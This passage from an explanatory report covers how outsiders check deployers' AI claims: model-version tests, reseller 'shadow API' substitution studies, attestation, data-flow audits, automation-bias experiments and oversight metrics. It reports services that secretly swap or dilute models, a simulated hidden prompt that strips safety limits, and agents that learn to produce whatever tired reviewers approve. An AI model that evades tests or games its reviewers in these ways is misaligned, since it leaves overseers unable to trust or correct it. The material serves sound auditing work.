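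Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that this incentive can do serious damage. Wright and colleagues cite a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed.

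A city could use the same design for audits of hiring tools, though bias is harder to measure than smoke. Two honest auditors may disagree about which applicants to include or which threshold to use. There are also few auditors to assign. Gerchick and colleagues found only 11, three of whom had produced more than half of the reports. An auditor drawn at random might know little about the tool or already work for a competing vendor.

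Repeating a sample of the audits would be easier. Each year the city could pick a few published audits at random, obtain the applicant records behind them and recalculate the ratios. It would not need the model's code. An auditor who had used random numbers in place of real scores might then be caught, even if the employer was satisfied with the result. The city would also have to ask employers that have published no audits which tools they use and how much weight they give to the scores.

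## Outside tests of claims about model versions and data flows

An auditor with a company's logs can check many of the facts in a deployer's statement, but most readers don't have the logs. Researchers have tried to check two of those facts from outside. They test claims about the model version by sending questions to a service and studying its answers, and claims about data flow by watching where a website sends what people type.

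### What a product name leaves out

Many Australian agencies named Microsoft 365 Copilot in their transparency statements, but readers could not tell from this which model answered. Even the model names that programmers use can be too vague. Software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), and each request includes a model name. Some of these names are pointers that the company running the model can redirect to a different version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek moved the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. All nine developers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list of the versions their pointers currently led to.

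A model can also change because of a setting that the vendor chose once and forgot. Microsoft lets customers who rent a model on its cloud service accept new versions automatically, switch only when the current version expires, or keep the current version until Microsoft retires it and it stops working. A details page shows the exact version in use. If the housing office's vendor used this service, a vendor employee could look up the second of the eight facts there in a minute.

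Anthropic has made its model names more stable. Its *Model IDs and versioning* states that each identifier refers to one fixed model, although short aliases for some older models can still change which version they refer to. The company can also still update the software around a model, such as its safety filters, which occasionally changes the model's behaviour slightly.

The same model can also behave differently from one host to another. Many hosts compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, which saves memory but can change the answers. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven hosting services, and only Together AI stated the precision it used for each model. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, can also affect its answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts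 reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often services change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies accept requests for particular models. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible first words of its reply, and counted any sudden shift as a suspected change. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Some may have been changes of hardware rather than model. Two companies replied to the researchers' questions but would not give details.

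### A complete version fact

A version fact needs five parts. The entries for the housing office are invented.

| Part | Housing office's entry | What could change unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model company's legal name | Who answers for the model |
| Exact identifier | "summit-4-2026-09-30", a fixed version and not a pointer | The model itself |
| Hosting service | The cloud company that runs the model, and the precision it uses | Compression and content filters |
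| Date fixed | In use since 14 October 2026, with automatic updates off | Whether earlier test results still apply |
| Settings that change behaviour | System prompt number 12, with a limit of 200 words; low randomness | What the summaries leave out |

The vendor may want to keep its prompt secret, but readers could still tell when it had changed if the vendor gave a version number and a date. The host should be listed on its own line because the same model can have different filters and retirement dates on different hosts. For example, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September.

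### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model can answer the same question in many ways. It gives each possible answer a probability and, at most settings, picks among them partly at random, so a single odd reply proves very little.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat checking whether a service runs the model it claims to run as a statistical problem. They write P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the claimed model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) for the probability that the service does. The service is honest if the two are equal for every prompt a customer might send. An auditor cannot see either set of probabilities in full, so the auditor samples answers from both the model and the service and tests whether chance alone could easily explain the difference.

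Several tests on compressed models gave mostly poor results. Models could often name their family or developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about details such as size or precision produced a reliable answer. Programs trained to recognise a model's style told an original from its compressed version about half the time, no better than chance. On a widely used set of exam questions, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and its compressed version 77.84%. Probabilities like those Chauvin and colleagues recorded were more informative, but many services do not return them.

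A customer might reasonably not care about a loss of a third of a percentage point, but the loss can be larger on particular tasks. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, scored 20.4% on a set of mathematics problems before compression and 15.2% after.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor must have a copy of the claimed model and proceeds as follows:

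1. Choose 100 ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Send each prompt once to the service, and run it 100 times on the copy.
3. Score every answer by how unexpected its words are to the claimed model. At each word, the copy ranks all the words that could come next, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the words in the answer.
4. For each prompt, find where the service's score falls among the copy's 100 scores. If it is higher than 73 of them, its position is 0.73. Break ties at random.
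5. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service runs the claimed model, about ten should fall in each tenth of the range. If it runs something else, they tend to bunch together.

Finally, the auditor sorts the positions, compares each with where it would fall if they were evenly spaced, and adds up the squared differences. If an honest service would produce a total that large less than 5% of the time, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the copy.

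Zhu and colleagues simulated services that changed the model for 0% to 100% of requests. The table shows the share of trials in which the test detected the change, averaged over that range.

| What the simulated service did | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Compressed the weights to 8 bits | 5–13% |
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 39–64% |
| Added a hidden prompt to remove the model's safety limits | 86–90% |

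The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples), and it beat two rival tests when the service used a completely different model. But it could barely detect mild compression. The auditor has to run a copy of the model, so the test cannot check a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

When the researchers tried the test on live services, it flagged two that offered Llama-3.2-3B, one in 96% of trials and the other in 99%. A test can also correctly find a difference that has nothing to do with which model is running. A rival test flagged a service offering Mistral-7B in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

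### How many questions a test needs

The simplest test uses questions with known answers. Suppose the claimed model gets 90% of a question set right and a cheaper substitute gets 80%. The auditor will accept a 5% chance of accusing an honest service and wants an 80% chance of catching a swap. The standard approximation for the number of questions is:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 69

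The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 69 questions, the auditor would expect about 62 correct answers from the claimed model and 55 from the substitute. Because scores are whole numbers, the exact rates differ slightly from 5% and 80%. An auditor who suspected a swap at 57 or fewer correct answers would wrongly accuse a service running the claimed model 4% of the time and catch the substitute 75% of the time.

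This assumes the auditor already knows the 90% figure. If the auditor has to measure it by questioning the genuine model as well, they need to ask each model about 157 questions.

Smaller differences take far more questions to detect. If the service used the substitute for only one request in ten, its overall accuracy would be 89%, and the auditor would need about 5,700 questions. Detecting the compressed version of Llama-3-70B from its exam score would take almost 100,000, several times as many as the exam contains.

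### Honest services that look dishonest

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses the term "dilution" for replacing the claimed model on only some requests. A service can save money this way while most of its answers still come from the claimed model. But an honest service may look suspicious because it has changed a setting, such as the amount of randomness or the penalty for repetition.

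*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish an honest change of setting from a substituted model. A change of setting tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less likely under the claimed model, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that stand out. The test adjusts for the shift that all the answers share, then counts those that are still unusual.

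After the company recalibrated the rank-based test to tolerate honest differences in settings, the test detected none of the cases in which a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests. *API-TAIL* detected such swaps at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, and its false-alarm rate was no more than 7% for any of 26 honest endpoints. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. However, the new test failed completely in one comparison, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform. The company was also comparing its own method with an adapted version of someone else's.

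Both tests require a copy of the model. *KBF* (2026) describes a third test that uses the developer's official service for comparison instead, so it can check resellers of private models. Its questions are at the edge of a model's knowledge. The test caught all 155 substitutions that the researchers considered financially worthwhile and flagged none of the 16 controls, in which no model had been substituted. With so few controls, the true rate of false accusations could plausibly be as high as 17%.

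### The shadow API study

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of resellers known in the paper as "shadow APIs". These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini where the developers do not, and they do not document how they obtain it. The researchers identified 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers, and tested three in depth between September and December 2025.

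Researchers tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. They sent each endpoint probing questions and compared its answers with fingerprints of known models, which are records of how those models typically respond. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the answers from the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model but differed from it more than expected.

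The researchers also tried the method on six endpoints they had built, where they knew the right answer. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. If those rates applied to the resellers, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone is very unlikely to explain eleven failures. Individual results are less certain. In four of the eleven, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, which is hard to explain as simple cost-cutting.

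In the fingerprint check, all three resellers appeared to be running the genuine Gemini-2.5-flash. Yet through them the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the amount of reasoning the model did before answering. A statement giving only the model's identifier would have been accurate but badly misleading, so a statement of the model version should also include its settings.

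These results should not be applied to ordinary software vendors. The three services came from an unregulated market in which most sellers do not reveal who they are, and four of the 17 had closed before the researchers wrote up their work. A city's vendor has a contract and a reputation to lose, but it may rent its model through an intermediary it has never tested.

### Who is in a position to test

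An outsider usually interacts with the deployer's application, not directly with the model. In the housing office, only caseworkers can open the product, and the vendor's instructions and 200-word limit shape everything it writes. An applicant who receives a decision letter has no answers to analyse. Even a caseworker could not run the rank-based test properly without knowing the vendor's full prompt. The software company could test the model it rents, but it has little reason to publish an embarrassing result.

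Contracts can also hinder outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either expressly or through broad clauses about competing products. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing.

A determined supplier can defeat tests that rely only on outputs, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

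As a more modest check, the housing office can still repeat its local test whenever the vendor reports a change, and every few months regardless. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers can update a model without changing its endpoint, and cites research showing that a new version can be better on average but worse on particular tasks. In June, 7% of 300 summaries left out something important. If the true rate had since risen to 13%, a fresh sample of 300 would have roughly an 80% chance of revealing the increase. That would show that summaries were leaving out applicants' letters more often, but not which model was running.

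### Hardware attestation and signed records

Cai and colleagues think hardware offers stronger evidence than a model's outputs do. Some recent processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what happens inside. The processor computes a hash, a short code derived from the software and model files loaded there, and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. This signed report is called an attestation. A customer compares the hash with one the model's developer has published, and the two would differ if even a single weight had been changed.

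Running a model in a sealed area slows a busy server only slightly. In a test with a small Llama model, it reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one request at a time. Adoption is harder because the host needs suitable hardware and must offer attestations, and someone must publish hashes that customers can trust. Customers must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

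For the housing office, an attestation could confirm that a particular model ran on a particular machine. It would not prove that the vendor sent every application to that machine or that the summaries were accurate. It also would not cover the vendor's prompt if the vendor added it elsewhere, or show what the vendor did with a doctor's letter before or after the model processed it.

A simpler method would be for the host to send a digitally signed record with each answer, giving the model's identifier, the settings and the time. The signature would prove who made the record and that nobody had altered it since, but a host can sign a false record. The record would mainly be useful in a dispute, because a customer who later proved that the host had swapped the model would have the host's signed statement that it had not.

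Abraham and Bucknall found no developer among the nine that let outsiders confirm that the model answering them was the one in its published safety tests. The closest option they found was at Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A researcher can record the hash and return to the same version later, but must still trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies.

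### Comparing privacy policies with network traffic

Researchers check claims about data flow by recording what a device sends and comparing it with the company's privacy policy. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) introduced PoliCheck, a tool that does this for phone apps. It turns each sentence of the policy into a statement about who collects which type of data, then matches these statements with the data types and recipients in the app's traffic.

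An app's privacy policy might clearly disclose that an advertising company receives email addresses, or refer vaguely to "personal information". It might also omit the recipient or deny sharing the data at all. Sending data to an advertiser does not break the policy if the policy discloses it. Of 13,796 Android apps, up to 42.4% omitted or wrongly described some of their flows of sensitive data.

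However, software makes mistakes when it reads policies. *PoliGraph* (2022) used a newer method on 8,757 apps and found that PoliCheck had undercounted clear disclosures for every type of data it compared. A person therefore needs to read the policy before anyone accuses a single company. Language models may improve the automated step, and *LADFA* (2026) uses them to extract data flows from policies.

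In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues created new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and searched the recorded network traffic for the prompt, the user's name and email address, and links to the conversation. Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared some information with at least one other company. Fifteen shared the conversation's web address or identifier. Three sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how people use a website. Private modes, where available, greatly reduced this sharing.

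The study used one prompt in one browser, so it could miss data flows that occur only in other situations. Data sharing alone also does not show that a company broke its policy. Jazlan and colleagues cite earlier work that compared data collection with privacy policies for add-ons that connect versions of ChatGPT to outside services. Only 5.8% disclosed their data collection in their policies.

The housing office could copy this method by having an employee submit a made-up application and doctor's letter and record what the browser sends. If the vendor's page contained a tool like Clarity, the letter might be going to a company that neither the city nor the applicant had heard of.

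### What traffic cannot reveal

Someone watching a browser's traffic can see which server first receives the data, but not where the data goes next. For example, Microsoft Copilot sends its Clarity data through Copilot's own web address, and ChatGPT's traffic to its own address contained fields related to the analytics services Datadog and Statsig. The table applies this limit to the housing office's third fact.

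| Claim | What browser traffic can show | What else would be needed |
|---|---|---|
| The application goes to the software company | The transfer itself | Nothing, for the application tested |
| The software company sends it to the model company | Usually nothing, because the transfer is between servers | The software company's logs and its contract with the model company |
| Nobody else receives it | An unexpected recipient would disprove the claim, but finding none would not prove it | An audit of both companies' outgoing data |
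| Both companies delete it within 30 days | Nothing | Deletion logs and an auditor's check of servers and backups |
| Neither company trains models on it | Nothing | Records of training data, or sworn testimony |

If a model later repeated an unusual phrase from the fictitious letter, that would suggest somebody had trained the model on the letter. The absence of such phrases would prove very little, because models do not reproduce most of their training data.

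For retention and training, the office therefore has to rely on contracts, audits and courts. A contract obliges the vendor to delete the letter and gives the city a remedy if the vendor doesn't, but evidence of deletion has to come from an audit or a court order.

The office should word its statement as a claim about the city's own documents and actions: "Our contract requires both companies to delete applications within 30 days, and we last checked the deletion log on 3 November 2026." A journalist could request both the contract and the log. If the office wrote only "Both companies delete applications within 30 days", it would be making a claim about events on servers that the city has never seen.

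## Experiments and field records on human oversight

Organisations that deploy AI, including Australian social services agencies, commonly state that a human makes the final decision. To show that this is true, an organisation needs a log recording that someone with authority opened each case and acted on it before the decision took effect. It also needs evidence that its reviewers change wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, to show that their involvement matters. Many experiments have examined how well reviewers do this, and the results should worry anyone who relies on the statement alone.

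### Three kinds of oversight

In the housing office, a caseworker approves case by case, accepting or changing every proposed place in the queue. If the software filled the queue by itself and a caseworker stepped in only when something looked wrong, the caseworker would be monitoring for exceptions. A manager who studies three months of rankings and notices that families with medical letters are repeatedly ranked near the bottom is reviewing totals.

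These three arrangements catch different mistakes. Someone who approves each case can notice that a summary left out a letter, if they have enough time to open the application. Monitoring takes much less labour, but the reviewer sees only what attracts attention. Reviewing totals can reveal a pattern that nobody could see in a single file, but too late to help the families already ranked. "Human oversight" could mean any of the three, so a deployer should state which one it uses.

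Monitoring for exceptions works only if the right cases reach a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) on 750 audits of patient records. They looked for the rule that would send the fewest cases to a clinician while making the agent and clinician together 76% reliable. Two agents were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but the first needed a human to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. A deployer therefore can't use a vendor's accuracy figure to work out how many reviewers it needs.

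### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system recommends, even when better evidence is at hand. Much of the early research took place in flight simulators. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. Across the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

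| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid did better overall because it was usually right. An organisation could truthfully report such an improvement while its staff let most of the system's mistakes through. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it.

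Professionals made similar errors. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The same pilots later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A deployer that asks its reviewers whether they check the output may likewise get a sincere but misleading answer.

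Some obvious remedies did little to reduce these errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made them as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events when the aid gave no alert. *Automation Bias*, an earlier study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. A housing office that adds a second signature or a training course should therefore measure whether it helped.

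### Automation bias with language models

A language model's answer contains more that could persuade a reader than a warning light does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

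Doctors given error-free AI advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with flawed advice than with error-free advice, but not how they would have done alone.

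Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 of these decisions, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been harder. Still, a housing office should be careful about assuming that quotations from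 the application would make its summaries safer, because caseworkers might check the quotation and never notice the letter that the summary left out.

Experiments on public officials have had less alarming results. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. Members of the public in the second study followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, but the civil servants in the third did not. The researchers suspected that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination.

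That result conflicts with *Putting a human in the loop*, in which participants followed an algorithm's recommendations more closely than almost identical ones from people. Both experiments compare two kinds of adviser, so an official who defers equally to software and to human experts would show no automation bias on this measure, but might still approve a wrong recommendation.

When people see advice may matter more than where it comes from. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's estimate. They changed only a minority of their predictions. They also knew that the program was right just 68% of the time, which probably made them less willing to change their answers. This is another reason to record a reviewer's provisional decision before showing them the output.

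### When people and AI do worse together

People who review an AI system's output can make better decisions than people working alone, but worse decisions than the AI would make by itself. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as deployers promise in their statements.

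The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large effect). But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, a small effect, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from the same set of experiments show the difference:

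| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, while people who are poor at it overrule the machine at the wrong moments. Explanations and confidence scores, which vendors often offer as aids to oversight, made no significant difference on average.

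These experiments predate today's models, but newer evidence is consistent with them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using it did not clearly outperform the AI alone. As models improve, more deployers will have systems that perform better on average than the people reviewing them.

A human reviewer can still be useful. A caseworker may know that a family's phone has been cut off, or may have authority to make an exception, and an accuracy score includes neither. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions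 in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

In the studies that gave both explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). In studies with explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Feedback is still worth considering for a housing office, because its caseworkers seldom find out that a summary misled them. Showing them the 21 faulty summaries from the June test would be a simple way to start.

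### Reviewers at work

Laboratory participants have a fixed number of cases and nobody waiting for the next one, unlike many people who oversee AI at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise AI agents that write software. The developers set limits in advance on what an agent could do, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They put most of their effort into this setup and review, and rarely watched an agent while it was working.

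Some checked thoroughly, and one said, "I read every single line." Others relied on four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, or trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same technology company as Dhanorkar and colleagues, and all 17 were describing their own habits. They also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary. But they were experienced users in well-resourced firms, and the researchers expect other users to find oversight harder.

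Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. As an agent does more, its supervisor practises the underlying task less, knows less about the current state of the work, and approves one request after another with less and less attention. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to produce whatever a tired person will accept. The researchers recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI.

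Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise while it runs. Their position paper draws on other people's research, some of it early or based on self-reports, so the decline it predicts is plausible but not yet well measured in ordinary offices.

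Records from insurers and public agencies are rarer than interviews but can be more revealing. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an article by the news organisation ProPublica, describes internal documents from the American health insurer. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. Cigna said that the software only matched codes and was not AI. The statement "a doctor makes the final decision" would have been literally true despite how brief the reviews were.

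From 2014, job centres in Poland used a national scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Staff had little time, feared trouble with their supervisors and tended to regard the score as objective. An excellent system could have had the same override rate, so the rate alone does not show why staff rarely changed the category.

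### Do oversight rules excuse poor systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them and, worse, that the policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the human reviewer, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame that reviewer.

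An experiment gives this argument some indirect support. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants were seven percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm's help when they could adjust its recommendation. They also felt more confident in the results, although accuracy fell. The participants were judging a system they would use themselves, so the public might react differently to a promise that officials can overrule a system.

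The law may not force deployers to do much better. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the EU's oversight duty requires providers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but deployers control some of its causes, such as workload and motivation. A regulator would also struggle to prove that the bias had affected a decision, because the right decision is often unknown.

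Defenders of oversight reply that it can work when reviewers have time, information and authority. The best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared those scores with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had information the tool lacked, including what the caller had told them.

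Green's argument and this reply can be reconciled. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before they adopt it. Allegheny's records are evidence of that kind. A deployer that has never measured its reviewers' performance cannot rely on Allegheny's records, because its staff may have less time, see only the summary, or have to explain every disagreement with the software.

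### How long a reviewer has

Time is the easiest of these conditions to check. Suppose three officers at a benefits agency each work 7.5 hours on a day when software sends them 900 recommendations. The most time they can give each case is:

(3 × 7.5 × 60) ÷ 900 = 1.5 minutes

If it takes six minutes to read an application properly, the officers could read at most 225 of the 900 applications, or a quarter, even with no breaks, meetings or telephone calls. A journalist could do the same calculation with staffing and caseload figures from a budget document, without access to the software.

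The agency can do better by publishing the median review time from its log and the share of cases in which the officer opened the original application. The mean can mislead because a single file left open over lunch raises it, making the other reviews look more careful than they were. Review times can reveal that an officer did not read an application, for example when a ten-page application was reviewed in four seconds, but they cannot prove that an officer who took longer was paying attention.

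### Planting known errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting some. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same method for AI, and suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break, a different task or more training.

Suppose the agency includes 20 recommendations with known errors among the 900, and the officers catch 12. The catch rate is 60%, but with only 20 errors the 95% interval is wide, from about 39% to 78%. If the officers had caught 60 of 100, the interval would be about 50% to 69%. The agency could collect 100 such cases over several weeks, which would also show whether the officers do worse late in the day.

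Planted errors have to resemble real ones. An absurd recommendation is easy to catch, but nothing on the screen looks odd when a medical letter is missing. The agency should use fictional applicants, or remove the planted cases before they affect anyone. It also needs to count how often officers change recommendations that were right, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

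Staff may reasonably object to being tested with planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge individuals. If managers do so, officers have a reason to hunt for planted errors rather than read cases. Publishing one figure for the whole team reduces this problem and gives outsiders the information they need.

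### Why an override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the easiest of these measures for deployers to calculate, but the least informative when published alone. The table shows three invented offices that each review 1,000 outputs and change only wrong ones.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Share caught | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 20 | 90% | 1.8% | 2 |
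| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 9% | 1.8% | 182 |
| Poor system, careful reviewers | 200 | 90% | 18% | 20 |

The first two offices would publish the same override rate, although one lets through 91 times as many errors as the other. The third office has the highest override rate and is far safer than the second. A falling rate is also hard to interpret, because the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. The housing office's 11.5% is hard to interpret too, and some of it may reflect caseworkers' preferences about order rather than corrections.

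An override rate is much more useful alongside a catch rate, because readers can then estimate how many errors got through, which they cannot do from the statement "a human makes the final decision". Suppose the benefits officers also changed 45 of the 880 real recommendations, and every change corrected an error. If they catch 60% of errors, there were about 75 in total (45 ÷ 0.6), and 30 got through. Across the interval for the catch rate, the number that got through could range from about 13 to 71. This estimate is rough and depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones.

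The agency could replace that sentence with the following, in which the details are again invented:

> On 12 November 2026, three officers reviewed 900 recommendations one by one. The median review took 50 seconds, and officers opened the original application in 310 cases. We had planted errors in 20 of the recommendations, and officers caught 12. They changed 45 of the other 880, but none of the 100 that we had checked beforehand and found correct. An officer can change any recommendation without a supervisor's approval.

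An auditor could recalculate most of this from the log. The catch rate is easier to manipulate, because an agency that writes its own planted errors can choose ones that are easy to spot. A regulator or a university could supply the errors instead, and withhold the list of errors until the officers had finished.

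## Incidents, court cases and reporting channels

Reviewers miss some errors, and the people affected are often the first to notice them. In the five cases below, someone tested what an organisation had told the public, a client or a court about its AI.

### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied for a refund and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In the small-claims ruling *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88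 in damages.

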